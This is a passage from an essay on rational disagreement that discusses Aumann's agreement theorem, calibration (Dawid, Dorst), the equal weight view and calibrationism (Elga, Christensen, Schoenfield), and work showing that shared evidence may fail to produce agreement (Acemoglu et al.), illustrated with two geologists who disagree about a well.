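The example is somewhat rigged, because the irrational B always says what A least expects. But if an irrational B picked heads or tails at random, A would still end up 86% sure that B was irrational and see only an 8% chance of being wrong. The result depends more on how sure A was to begin with, since a reliable person would very rarely contradict a 99% reliable oracle. It also depends on A's assumption that A cannot be the irrational one.

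According to the post, people who "agree to disagree" may mean that they trust each other's reasoning in general but not on the subject in dispute. That fits everyday experience quite well. *Aumann-agreement is common* points out that people resolve most differences of opinion so quickly that they never think of them as disagreements. For example, a traveller who doesn't know when a ferry leaves checks the company's timetable and believes it. The disagreements that last are mostly between people who don't trust each other.

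This is a problem for arguments from how common lasting disagreement is, because the cases that come to mind are ones where trust had already failed. But it doesn't show that the mistrust is innocent. The post's example of lasting disagreement is politics, where people suspect their opponents of misrepresenting the facts to gain power. That is a doubt about honesty, which Anna doesn't have about Ben.

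### Why this doesn't contradict Aumann's theorem

None of this contradicts Aumann's theorem, which applies only to people with the same prior. Anna and Ben agreed that there was a 50% chance of water, but they had different priors about reliability. If someone had asked them, before they looked at any evidence, how likely water would be if Ben studied his survey and said "10%", Anna would have answered 25% and Ben 10%.

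*Aumann's Agreement Revisited* borrows an example from E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook that shows how much such a difference can matter. Two television viewers both think there is a 90% chance that a certain drug is safe. A Mr N then claims on the news that it is unsafe. Both viewers are sure he would say this if the drug were unsafe, and they differ only on how likely he would be to say it about a safe drug. The first viewer puts that chance at 1%, and the second, who considers him a scaremonger, puts it at 99%. The first viewer's probability that the drug is safe falls to 8%, while the second viewer's stays at 90%.

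If Anna and Ben had shared a prior about reliability, they would have agreed about the well too. For example, if both had thought that Ben was overconfident and Anna was not, both would have said 75%. So an onlooker can infer from the theorem that one of its conditions has failed. Here, that condition is the common prior. The onlooker can't infer from the theorem why their priors differ, or whether either of them is at fault.

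### Why a forecaster expects to be calibrated

Anna has an obvious reason to doubt Ben's figure, since she has never seen his record. It is less obvious why she should take her own figure at face value if she has never seen her own record either. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives part of the answer. It proves that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect to be calibrated if he learns the outcome of each forecast before making the next.

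The simplest case is a forecaster who every day names a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. He has already taken all past days into account, so he regards each new day as the toss of a fair coin. Suppose the actual maximum is higher than the temperature he named on 80 days out of 100. Anyone else would conclude that he guesses too low, but he sees 80 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. Although the chance of at least 80 heads is about one in two billion, if he remains coherent, he must put the result down to luck and go on giving even odds. In Dawid's words, he must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated", however strong the evidence.

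The general theorem lets a critic test the forecaster on any set of days, as long as she decides whether to include each day before she knows its outcome. She could pick the days when he gave about a 30% chance of rain, or those that followed a wet day. The forecaster is certain, by his own probabilities, that if the set goes on for ever, the share of its days with rain will come to match his average forecast for them. This is because he expects each day's gap between outcome and forecast to average zero, given everything he knew the day before. Such gaps tend to cancel out, so their average shrinks towards zero.

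The theorem describes what the forecaster expects, and he may be wrong. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This person's beliefs are coherent, and he will expect a perfect record until one of his forecasts turns out to be wrong.

Dawid showed that a forecaster with a bad record is incoherent if he corrects for it by adjusting the probabilities he arrives at. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days when he said 30%, so the next time he arrives at 30%, he says 20% instead. He already knew his record when he arrived at 30%, so he is giving the same event two different probabilities on the same information.

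Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster would have so much faith in his own calibration. He thought people should modify or discard their probabilities once their records show a clear conflict with reality, as doctors do with a computer program for medical diagnosis. Doing so breaks the rules of coherence, which made him less confident that those rules apply everywhere. He left open a small chance that some coherent set of probabilities could be self-correcting, but Oakes (1985) proved that none can be.

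Anna probably doesn't get this kind of feedback, since a well can take months to dig. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers people who give many probabilities without learning how any of them turned out. If the questions are all of a similar kind, these people expect to be well calibrated only if they also regard the answers as independent. Anna might instead think that one undetected mistake could affect all her readings of rock samples, in which case she can coherently expect to be poorly calibrated.

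But this doesn't give Anna a reason to lower her figure. Dorst (2023) explains in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* that a coherent person's best estimate of how many of her 80% claims are true has to be 80%, because otherwise she would revise the claims. Similarly, Anna may think that the true share of her 90% claims could be anywhere from 75% to 100%, but if her best estimate were 75%, she would no longer be saying 90%. Coherence doesn't require her to take Ben's probabilities at face value as it does her own, so she can treat the two differently without being vain.

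This result is about ideal reasoners. Real people can look at a bad record and adjust, and Dawid thought they should. But they have to see the record first, because they can't tell that their numbers are too extreme just by checking that their reasoning is coherent.

### How a rational person can be badly calibrated

Even if Anna can't see Ben's miscalibration directly, she might think it must come from some fault in his reasoning that he ought to have noticed. Psychologists often reason this way about the people they test. In a typical test, people say which of two cities is larger and how confident they are. When Dorst gave such a test to 200 Americans, they averaged 75% confidence on the harder questions but got only 45% of them right. Many researchers take results like these to show that people are more confident than their evidence justifies. Dorst accepts that the mismatch is real but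 asks whether the conclusion follows.

Miscalibrated people aren't always irrational. One of his examples is Georgie, who is wrong about most of her geography because her teacher gave her an outdated textbook. Her conclusions were still reasonable given the evidence she had. In another example, someone will draw one coin from an urn of sixty double-headed and forty double-tailed coins and toss it ten times. Anyone who knows this should be 60% confident of heads on each toss. But the tosses will all land the same way, so either 100% or 0% of these 60% claims will be true, and the rational person is certain to be miscalibrated.

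Dorst does think the psychologists' inference often works. Suppose someone called Calvin gave fifty answers, each with 80% confidence. At first, we think the average confidence his evidence justified was equally likely to be any figure from 60% to 99%. There is then a 37.5% chance that it was below 75%, which would make him substantially too confident. Then we learn that only 70% of his answers were right. If we know nothing relevant that Calvin didn't, the chance that he was substantially too confident should rise to 78%.

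But suppose we also know that the test was tricky in a way he couldn't have foreseen, so that answers like his tend to be right ten percentage points less often than his evidence suggested. Then the same score of 70% should *lower* the chance that he was substantially too confident, from 37.5% to 22%, because a reasonable person would get roughly that score on such a test.

A test can also be tricky through bad luck. In an earlier draft of the paper, Dorst (2021) simulated a woman called Bianca who can see exactly how biased a coin is. She guesses how each coin in a series has landed and states the right confidence every time. Over all the simulated tests she is perfectly calibrated. But on tests where she got 60% of her guesses right, her average confidence was about 73%, and where she got 90% right, it was 77%. A low score comes partly from coins that were hard to call, which she can see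 and allow for, and partly from bad luck, which she can't. So anyone who picks out the tests with low scores will find Bianca overconfident on them, even though she judges every coin's bias correctly.

Dorst's "hard" questions were those that fewer than 75% of people got right, so he had also picked them by their results. However, luck of this kind explains only a small part of what he found. People were overconfident on his test as a whole, averaging 80% confidence but getting 68% of answers right. When he simulated a Bianca who made some random errors, 183 tests out of eight million had a score as low as 51.5%, while people had scored 45% on the hard questions.

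He got a closer match by supposing that a person's evidence about a subject can be misleading on many questions at once, as Georgie's textbook was. But he thought of applying this model to the city test only after seeing the results, and he says readers should be quite cautious about the comparison. The study shows that sensible people with misleading evidence could produce results much like these, but not that the people he tested were sensible.

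The possibility that Ben is miscalibrated is enough for him and Anna to disagree honestly. If he learned to read surveys from a manual based on a region with different rock, his 90% claims might come true only 75% of the time without any fault in his reasoning. Anna can then halve his log-odds, which lowers 90% to 75%, without accusing him of anything. But her own manual could be just as bad, and she would be as slow to notice as Georgie was.

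### Is Anna's trust in herself a self-favouring prior?

Anna gives her own log-odds full weight and Ben's half weight. Cowen and Hanson would object that if her only reason is that she is Anna, this is the kind of self-favouring prior that people condemn in others. A commenter on *Aumann's Agreement Revisited* made a related objection, that the same puzzle arises for mistrust, since people's opinions about who is trustworthy should converge as well.

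If Anna has no evidence about either person's calibration, the objection succeeds. Dawid's theorem doesn't help her, because it applies equally to Ben. She knows he takes his own number at face value for the same reason she does, so she can't use that reason to decide between them.

But Anna may have some evidence about their calibration, and it can be accurate but unrepresentative. Suppose that she and Ben are equally overconfident, so that each is right three times in four when they claim 90%. Anna has checked ten of her own 90% claims and found nine right. She has also checked four of Ben's and found two right. A person who is right three times in four has about a one-in-four chance of getting at least nine out of ten, and about the same chance of getting no more than two out of four. This evidence gives Anna good reason to trust herself more, but she would have trusted Ben more if the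 luck had gone the other way. Ben may have seen similarly lucky results in his own favour.

The way people come across evidence can also mislead them. If villages call Anna in whenever one of Ben's wells comes up dry, and call Ben in after Anna's failures, each will see mostly the other's mistakes. They didn't choose which cases they see, and they may not realise how few of the other's successes they hear about.

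Cowen and Hanson could answer that Anna and Ben should share their evidence. She can tell him about her nine out of ten, and he can tell her about the wells she never saw. Even the weights are informative, since Ben would be unlikely to halve Anna's log-odds unless he had seen her get things wrong. If they shared a prior before any of these experiences, and each trusted the other to have interpreted their own experiences correctly, Aumann's theorem would apply to reliability too, and they would end up agreeing about both reliability and the well.

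This is a good answer, and it means that unrepresentative evidence is not enough on its own to keep people disagreeing. They must also doubt each other's accounts of that evidence. When Ben says that most of his wells struck water, Anna has to ask whether he counted the doubtful ones as successes and whether he remembers the bad years. She thinks he overstates his evidence about rock, so she may well think he overstates his evidence about himself. He thinks the same about her. Each discounts what the other says about their own reliability, so comparing notes can reduce their disagreement without ending it. A written list of wells and results would help more, because neither would have to rely on the other's judgement.

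So hidden miscalibration can explain a lasting disagreement between two people who have no such list and have reason to doubt each other's memory, but it is a poor explanation if they have the list and don't look at it.

### When a disagreement involves no self-deception

Anna and Ben can disagree without deceiving themselves if the following conditions hold for both of them.

- They state the probabilities they really hold, and they didn't arrive at them out of a wish to win, to look good or to feel clever.
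- They have no scored record that would show which of them is better calibrated, and they haven't passed up an easy chance to get one.
- They weight each other's opinions differently because of what they have experienced, and they took that experience as it came, however unrepresentative it turned out to be.
- They would change the weights if a good record appeared, even if it favoured the other person.

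The second condition is the easiest for an outsider to check. If the county keeps a register of wells and Anna has never looked herself up in it, she may be avoiding evidence, and her sincerity does not excuse that. The other conditions depend on people's motives or on what they would do in circumstances that may never arise, and people are not very good at judging either in themselves.

The academics who told Cowen and Hanson that trying to disagree less would destroy their identity seem to fail the first condition, because their reason for keeping their opinions has nothing to do with whether the opinions are true. Two geologists who have dug few wells and kept no records could easily meet all four conditions. One could then honestly say 75% and the other 25%, even though at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

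## The view that each side must discount its own judgement

Anna and Ben may be honest, but each gives their own figure full weight with little evidence that they should. Many philosophers would say that both should give their own figure less weight. On this view, a person should be only as confident in an answer as she expects to be reliable on the question, meaning likely to get it right, and she must estimate her reliability without relying on the reasoning that led her to the answer. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, calls this view calibrationism and illustrates it with a pilot who may be short of oxygen.

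### The pilot and the thermometer

A pilot flying to Hawaii works out from her gauges that she has enough fuel. Ground control then warns her that she is at risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning, and that pilots who do such calculations at her altitude get them right only half the time. Many people think she should then be 50% confident that she has enough fuel, even if her calculation was perfect. Philosophers call the warning higher-order evidence because it is about how well she can judge her fuel supply, rather than about the supply itself.

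Schoenfield builds calibrationism from two principles. The first, Bridge, is that the pilot's confidence should equal her expected reliability. But a cocky pilot could accept this and reply, "Pilots up here are right only half the time, but I've done the calculation and there is enough fuel, so this must be one of the times I'm right." The second, Independence, rules out this reply. Christensen (2011) defends a version of it for disagreements in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this version, a person deciding how much another's opinion should count may not rely on the reasoning behind her own. Otherwise someone who knows nothing about medicine could dismiss any number of doctors on the grounds that they disagree with him and he is right.

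If two equally good thermometers in a room give different readings, the owner of one has no reason to trust it over the other just because it is his. White, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), asks whether people should treat their own opinions the same way. If they should, it seems nobody can reasonably trust their own convictions over someone else's without already having a reason to think they are more likely to be right. White uses probability to argue that the consequences might be less bad than they seem.

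Bayes' rule shows how much an instrument's reading should count. If the instrument gives one of two readings, and is right with probability r whichever answer is true, then

odds after the reading = odds before the reading × r/(1 − r).

A pilot who starts at even odds and is right 60% of the time ends at 60%, as Bridge requires. But the two rules can give different answers when the starting odds aren't even. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, a later paper by Schoenfield, points out that an instrument no better than chance should leave people where they started. If the pilot was already 80% sure of her fuel because she remembers filling the tank, a warning that her reasoning is no better than chance should return her to 80%, not to the 50% that Bridge requires.

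### Elga's argument

Ruth and Sam watch a series of horse races with close finishes, and each thinks the other is just as good at seeing who won. In one race, Ruth is confident that horse A won and Sam is equally confident that horse B did. Could Ruth reasonably be 70% sure that she is right?

Elga (2007) argues in *Reflection and Disagreement* that she could not. If 70% were reasonable for one race, it would be reasonable for every race they disagree about. After a hundred disagreements, Ruth would expect to have been right in about seventy of them, and she would be almost certain that she was the better judge. But nobody has told her who won any of the races. She has only compared her answers with Sam's, and that can't show that he made most of the mistakes, even if he did.

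So Ruth should think that she and Sam are equally likely to be right. Elga calls this the equal weight view. It applies to people who count each other as peers, meaning that before they consider a question, each thinks that if they disagree, they are equally likely to be right.

Ruth can still take into account the circumstances of a disagreement. For example, she may already have thought that if they ever disagreed in very hot weather, Sam would be 80% likely to be the one who was wrong, because he can't think straight in the heat. If it is very hot when they disagree, she should be 80% confident that she is right. Her confidence should match what she would have said about such a disagreement before she formed a view of the race. Elga notes that this idea resembles Hanson's pre-priors, which also require people to set aside the opinions they happen to have.

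### Splitting a bill

Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Suppose Ruth and Sam owe $71, want to add a 20% tip, and will each pay half, rounded up to the nearest dollar. They do the sum in their heads. Ruth correctly calculates a tip of $14.20 and a share of $43. Sam mistakenly works out a tip of $18.20 and a share of $45. Both have good records at mental arithmetic, and neither is tired or drunk.

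Suppose Ruth and Sam are each right nine times in ten, independently, and never give the same wrong answer. The probability that both are right is 81%, that only Ruth is right 9%, that only Sam is right 9%, and that neither is right 1%. Their disagreement rules out the first case, and the other three total 19%. Ruth and Sam therefore each have a 9/19, or about 47%, chance of being right, and there is about a 5% chance that both are wrong.

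Elga compares the equal weight view with two rivals. The extra weight view allows people to favour their own assessments because they are theirs. The right-reasons view allows a person who has in fact judged the evidence correctly to keep that judgement despite the disagreement.

| View | Ruth, who did the sum correctly | Sam, who slipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weight | 47% for $43 and 47% for $45 | 47% for $43 and 47% for $45 |
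| Extra weight | Favours $43 | Favours $45 |
| Right reasons, in its strongest form | Stays at 90% for $43 | Should switch to $43 |

According to Christensen, even philosophers who oppose his general view typically concede that Ruth should not be much more confident in $43 than in $45. But what if Sam had said $450? Elga replies that Ruth would have expected, before doing the sum, to be right in most cases where Sam's answer struck her as insane, so she can favour her own. (If Sam finds her answer equally insane, and past disputes of this kind have gone either way, they are back to equal weight.)

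Christensen considers a harder case, in which both diners say they have checked their answers several times on paper and with a calculator. It seems Ruth can stay confident here. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that someone gets the same wrong answer after so many checks, and a one-in-1,000 chance that Sam is joking. Ruth knows that she isn't joking. Sam is then ten times as likely to be joking as either diner is to be mistaken, so Ruth should be about 92% sure of her answer. She could have worked this out before seeing the bill, so she hasn't broken Independence. When they do the sum in their heads, she also knows that she isn't joking, but slips are so common that this hardly matters.

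It is less clear whether Ruth may do the sum again. Brauer notes in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning" Ruth has to set aside could mean one particular calculation or that whole type of calculation. If it means only the calculation she has already done, a second one can count as new evidence. If it means the whole type, repeating the sum would not help her, even though most people would settle the matter that way.

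### The case for standing firm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that equal weight leaves out the evidence the two people started with. In his example, which Christensen discusses, two people called Right and Wrong regard each other as peers and study the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. Right arrives at 20% and Wrong at 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that both should have to revise their estimates equally when only one misread the evidence.

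In a variant, Wrong says 70% and a third person, Wronger, says 90%, although the evidence still supports 20%. It would be strange if compromising on 80% made that a reasonable opinion for them to hold. Kelly argues that what people should believe after a disagreement depends on their original evidence as well as on what everyone thinks of it, so Right can reasonably stay closer to her first answer than Wrong can to his.

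Christensen accepts that Wrong is less rational than Right even after they compromise, but he denies that this counts against equal weight. Wrong has properly accounted for one piece of evidence, his peer's disagreement, but he has still misread the rest, and no rule about disagreement can be expected to repair every earlier mistake. Right made no mistake, since she responded properly to Wrong's opinion, even though it was misleading evidence.

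Kelly also points out that the two opinions balance each other, while the original evidence favours Right. Christensen agrees that a third person who saw all of this should end up below 50%, because Right's opinion would help to confirm that person's own reading of the evidence. But Right can't use her own opinion as a check on itself, so her only new information is that a peer disagrees.

This reply seems to defend the equal weight view adequately against Kelly's examples. Kelly's position also has a practical weakness. If Ruth and Sam both try to follow the advice "stand firm if you reasoned correctly", Sam will stand firm on $45, because his sum looks correct to him. An onlooker who knows the answer can use Kelly's view to explain why Ruth is more reasonable, but Ruth and Sam can't use it until they have settled their disagreement.

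### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield has a different objection, which is that calibrationists say how confident a person should be but not what she should be confident in. Suppose the pilot has a 60% chance of being right, and she judges that there is enough fuel when her gauges show that there isn't.

One answer is that she should be 60% confident in her judgement that there is enough fuel. Schoenfield thinks this makes it too easy to be rational. Suppose someone with an excellent record of simple reasoning about coins sees a coin land heads a hundred times in a row and concludes that the next toss will be tails. This is the gambler's fallacy, but her expected reliability is high, so her high confidence is rational under this rule.

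The other answer is that the pilot should be 60% confident in the conclusion her evidence really supports, which is that there isn't enough fuel. This avoids the problem with the coin but gives odd results in other cases. Suppose a parent is 80% confident that her child will win a dance competition, then learns that she is always 20 percentage points too confident about her children. Her evidence must therefore support 60%. But if the rule tells her to go 20 points below what her evidence supports, she should be 40% confident. That is absurd, because moving to 60% already corrects for her bias.

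Ruth and Sam can ignore the dilemma if they only have to decide which of their two answers is more likely, because both versions of the rule give equal odds. The dilemma matters when someone's reliability is not 50%, as in most attempts to correct for overconfidence. In practice, people can only follow the version that starts from their own judgement, since they don't know when they have misread the evidence. The coin example shows that someone can discount her judgement exactly as she should and still believe something unreasonable. Schoenfield suggests that calibrationism might not be about which beliefs are rational.

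*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* describes a further problem. Before take-off, the pilot thinks that what her gauges show about the fuel does not depend on the state of her brain. If she follows ordinary Bayesian updating, she should therefore ignore the warning about hypoxia, just as Dawid's forecaster must ignore his bad record.

She could avoid this by treating her reasoning as an instrument from the start. But to return to 50% after the warning, she would have to start with no idea whether the gauges support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* shows that the gauges on their own would then support neither answer, so she would be wrong to judge that they support one. Schoenfield's tentative solution is to separate a person's instant opinions from those she would reach after long reflection. When forming an instant opinion, the pilot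 can treat her slower reasoning as an instrument and stop trusting it after the warning. Schoenfield offers this as a model of what real people do, not of ideal rationality.

Philosophers have not settled whether or how such evidence should affect beliefs. *More Hope for Conciliationism* also leaves the question open, but concludes that if such evidence should affect beliefs, people probably have to move towards the views of peers who disagree with them.

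### When neither knows how reliable the other is

Ruth and Sam had good records. Elga assumes that people already have some estimate of each other's competence. He doesn't address how to form one, a question he calls "huge, difficult, and domain-specific".

Ruth doesn't need to know Sam's reliability exactly. Suppose she knows that she is right 90% of the time. From the few bills she has seen Sam split, she thinks his reliability is equally likely to be 90% or 60%. For a single disagreement, she can use the average, 75%. She should then be about 69% confident in her own answer and 23% confident in his. *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) gives a more general rule for updating a belief when evidence about one's own reliability is uncertain, and applies it to hypoxia and peer disagreement.

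Without evidence about either person's reliability, there is no basis for taking an average. If Ruth knows only that each of them is right somewhere between 50% and 95% of the time, she could justify almost any conclusion about how much weight to give each judgement.

| How often Ruth is right | How often Sam is right | Probability of $43 | Probability of $45 | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
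| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 95% | 50% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

One response is to give both answers equal weight by default, as Cowen and Hanson recommended to John and Mary. But this doesn't give Ruth a definite number, since the top two rows of the table both treat her and Sam equally. The meaning of equal weight is also unclear when two people give different probabilities. Christensen imagines being 92% sure of something and learning that a peer is 91% sure. That should probably make him *more* than 92% sure, because it suggests he hasn't made a mistake, but splitting the difference would make him slightly less sure. Jehle and Fitelson, in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009), find that several of the most obvious ways to make the idea precise are untenable.

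Elga's argument doesn't establish equal weight as a default either. Suppose one of them, Ruth or Sam, calls 90% of the horse races correctly and the other 60%. They will disagree equally often whichever of them is the better judge, so the disagreements alone, however many, give Ruth no reason to change her confidence that she is the better one. If she starts at 50%, she has to stay there, as Elga says, and the same holds if she starts at 70%. Elga's argument shows only that someone who starts out counting Sam as an equal can't decide she is the better judge just because he disagrees. His example begins with two people who already count each other as equals, so it doesn't show that strangers must begin that way.

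Repeated disagreement can show that somebody is unreliable. In an example of Christensen's, 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate, and the rest are only 1% accurate. A woman who has excellent reason to think her almanac is one of the good ones compares it with a stranger's. If the entries answer yes-or-no questions and the two books' errors are independent, her confidence in her book's answer should fall from 98% to 60% when the books first disagree. But if they disagree on seventeen questions in a row, she can conclude that the stranger has a bad almanac and be more than 99% sure of her book's first answer. This works because she knows something about her own book that she doesn't know about his. If the stranger has equally good reason to trust his, he will conclude that hers is the bad one.

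Christensen considers two rules for people who lack this kind of independent evidence.

- (A) Someone must move towards the other person's opinion unless she has good reason to think that she is better informed or more likely to have reasoned correctly.
- (B) She must move towards it only as far as she has good reason to regard the other person as her equal, both in information and in reasoning.

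He rejects (A) because it leads to scepticism. Suppose a man in a tinfoil hat tells Ruth that most people are deluded and that he learned this from Elvis. The man disputes so many of Ruth's beliefs that if she sets them all aside, she has nothing left to show that she reasons better than he does. She would then have to revise nearly everything she believes under (A), but not under (B), because she also has no independent reason to think that the man is her equal.

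Christensen therefore favours something like (B), under which the pressure to revise depends on how strong the evidence of equality is. The less two people know about each other, the more room each has to keep their own opinion. This leaves a range of permitted weights, and if the evidence is weak enough, the range could allow both people to keep their original positions. (B) also gives people an incentive to stay ignorant. Ruth has to revise her opinion more for a colleague with a known record than for a stranger who might be just as good, so if she wants to keep her opinion, she is better off not asking about the stranger's record. People who do this on purpose are avoiding evidence, as Cowen and Hanson describe, and are no longer honestly ignorant.

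Another response is to suspend judgement. If Ruth has no idea how reliable she or Sam is, she might decline to give any probability at all, even 50%, since that is a definite opinion that commits her to accepting bets at better than even odds. But Elga worries that the equal weight view leads to a similar spinelessness, since intelligent people disagree about almost every interesting question in politics, philosophy and science. Suspending judgement also doesn't tell people what to do when they still have to act, as when Ruth and Sam have to pay the bill or a village has to choose where to dig its well.

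Calibrationists can't avoid the difficulty by applying their rule only when people know their exact reliability. As Schoenfield points out, even someone with a bad record usually has only a rough idea of how bad it is, and this is the kind of person the rule should restrain. It seems more reasonable to let the answer be as vague as the evidence about reliability. Two people should then give their views equal weight if they have good reason to think they are about equally competent, even without a formal record. Christensen notes that even opponents in a deep moral dispute may know that the other is honest, intelligent and familiar with the arguments. Where such evidence is weak or missing, calibrationism can't show that either person must adopt the other's view or meet in the middle.

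Even when there is a record, somebody has to decide whether it applies. Konigsberg (2012), in *The Real Problem of Disagreement*, imagines a player of the board game Cluedo who has been wrong 70% of the time when she inferred the murderer from the weapon and the room alone. If the evidence looks convincing this time, she may decide that this is one of the other 30%. Konigsberg thinks the player has no independent way to check, so whether she uses her record depends on the same judgement that the record is supposed to correct.

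Independence gives a partial answer. The player may not exempt herself because she feels sure, unless her record shows that she is right more often when she feels this sure. But she still has to decide which past games are similar enough to count. Similarity is easy to judge for restaurant bills, where one sum is much like another. It is harder to judge for a geologist whose recorded wells were all in limestone and who now has to assess a site on clay. To decide whether her old results are relevant, she needs the same knowledge of rock that her colleague doubts she has.

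## Whether more shared evidence ends the disagreement

Anna and Ben disagreed about the well after studying different evidence, and neither knew how good the other is at interpreting it. They could try to settle the disagreement without deciding whom to trust, by collecting much more evidence and looking at all of it together. This sometimes works, as it did for the students in Andreoni and Mylovanov's urn experiment when the public draws supplied the missing information. But the students knew how many balls of each colour every urn held, so they knew exactly what a black ball meant. Geologists, doctors and voters often have to work out what their evidence means while they are using it.

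### An endless series of readings

Suppose Anna and Ben want to know whether an aquifer, a layer of rock that holds water, lies under the whole district. Both start at 50%. A new instrument reads "wet" or "dry" at thousands of spots, and both of them see every reading.

If both know that the instrument is right 70% of the time, the readings are easy to interpret. They expect 70% of the readings to be wet if there is an aquifer and 30% if there isn't, so each wet reading multiplies the odds on an aquifer by 7/3 and each dry one divides them by 7/3. Ten more wet readings than dry ones would multiply the odds by about 4,800. Even if Anna had started at odds of 1:2 and Ben at 2:1, both would then put the probability of an aquifer above 99.9%.

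In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage stated the general idea that people who don't rule out the truth will eventually learn it from informative evidence, so those who see the same evidence will end up agreeing. Economists often use this idea to defend the common prior that Aumann's theorem needs, arguing that shared experience will have brought people's beliefs together, whatever they believed at first.

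*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows how much this defence depends on people knowing what the evidence means. Suppose 60% of the readings are wet, however many Anna and Ben take. Someone who is certain that the figure is either 70% or 30% will become certain that there is an aquifer and attribute the shortfall in wet readings to luck, much as Dawid's forecaster did with his 80 heads. Acemoglu and colleagues think real people would start to doubt the instrument, so they assume that each person gives at least a little probability to every possible frequency.

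This limits what a long series can do. Once Anna and Ben know the frequency of wet readings, further readings only confirm it. The whole series then counts as a single piece of evidence:

odds on an aquifer afterwards = odds before × (density at this frequency if there is an aquifer) ÷ (density at this frequency if there isn't).

The density is how thickly a person had spread her probability around that frequency before seeing any readings.

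Anna and Ben will agree about the frequency, and so about what share of the next thousand readings will be wet, but they may still disagree about whether there is an aquifer. There may be one that the instrument detects 70% of the time, or there may be none and the instrument is reacting to clay at 70% of the spots. This is an identification problem, because both explanations predict the same readings however many Anna and Ben take. Unless they drill a deep borehole, which could show which explanation is right, they can only rely on how plausible each one seemed beforehand.

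### When one expects 70% and the other 80%

Say Anna expects the instrument to be right about 70% of the time and Ben expects about 80%. Anna puts 99% of her probability between 67.5% and 72.5%, and Ben puts 99% of his between 77.5% and 82.5%. Each spreads the other 1% evenly from 0% to 100%, in case the instrument doesn't work the way they think.

After a very long series, 70% of the readings are wet. If there is an aquifer, this is in the middle of Anna's band, where her density is 0.99/0.05 + 0.01 = 19.81. If there isn't, she expected about 30%, and her density at 70% is 0.01. She divides the first density by the second and gets odds of 1,981 to 1, or a 99.95% probability of an aquifer.

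Ben expected about 80% wet readings if there was an aquifer and about 20% if there wasn't. The observed 70% is outside the range he expected in either case, and he had given it the same probability density, 0.01, in both. He learns that the instrument doesn't work as he thought, but his odds on an aquifer stay at 1 to 1.

| Share of wet readings | Anna's probability of an aquifer | Ben's probability of an aquifer |
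| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 0.05% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.95% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 99.95% |

They started in complete agreement, and an unlimited amount of shared evidence has moved them 50 points apart. Anna also learned surprisingly little from it. If she had known for certain that the instrument was right 70% of the time, a surplus of nine wet readings would have given her slightly better odds than the endless series did.

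Anna and Ben could both predict their disagreement. Before the first reading, Anna is about 99% sure that she will learn the truth and about 99% sure that Ben will learn nothing, while Ben is equally sure of the reverse. People with a common prior could not hold these opposing expectations.

Acemoglu and colleagues show how such expectations can change what people do. Suppose an asset pays 1 if some claim is true and nothing otherwise. Its owner gives the claim a probability of 1/3, and a buyer who can name the price gives it 2/3. If they expect shared evidence to bring them together, the buyer offers 1/3 at once, for an expected gain of 1/3. But suppose he thinks he will learn the truth and the owner won't. Then he does better to wait. He sees a 2/3 chance of learning that the claim is true, in which case he can still buy for 1/3 and gain 2/3, so his expected gain is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9.

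Anna and Ben's disagreement would also take a while to appear. Suppose that 70% of the readings are wet from the start.

| Readings so far | Anna | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 93% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 52% |

After 100 readings, Ben can still believe that his 80% instrument has had a slightly unlucky run. After 500, the shortfall is too large to be luck, so he gives up on the instrument and returns to his original opinion. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that people's opinions will stay close for any chosen length of time before separating, provided their doubts about the evidence are small enough. In one of their examples, two people start at 2/3 and 1/3 and know the frequencies to about three decimal places. The expected gap between them shrinks at first, starts growing rapidly after about 30 observations, and ends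 up at 5/9, wider than the initial 1/3. So two people who have come to agree on a question may still read the evidence differently, and more of it could separate them.

### Thin tails and fat tails

The paper's main theorem is that adding a tiny amount of doubt can make two people nearly certain they will never agree, no matter how exactly they think they know what the evidence means. Anna's and Ben's bands could be a hundred times narrower and a hundred times closer together, and Ben would still learn nothing from Anna's frequency as long as the bands didn't overlap.

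But the theorem shows only that *some* tiny doubt has this effect, and the doubt in the example is rather peculiar. The observed 70% is much closer to the 80% that Ben expected with an aquifer than to the 20% he expected without one, so he could have concluded that there is an aquifer and that the instrument is a bit worse than he thought. He doesn't because he spread his 1% evenly, which made a frequency ten points from his expectation seem no more likely than one fifty points away. If he had thought large errors less likely than small ones, the result would have made him more confident that there is an aquifer.

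| How Ben's density falls with distance from what he expected | His odds on an aquifer at 70% wet | His probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all (the even 1%) | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| In proportion to 1/distance | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| In proportion to 1/distance² | 25 to 1 | 96% |
| As a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 points | More than 10²⁰ to 1 | Practically 100% |

The far ends of a distribution are called its tails. A normal curve has thin tails, meaning its density falls off extremely fast. The observed 70% is two standard deviations from 80% and ten from 20%. If Ben becomes surer of his figure and halves the standard deviation, these distances double to four and twenty, and his odds rise enormously. So with thin tails, disagreement disappears as people's uncertainty shrinks.

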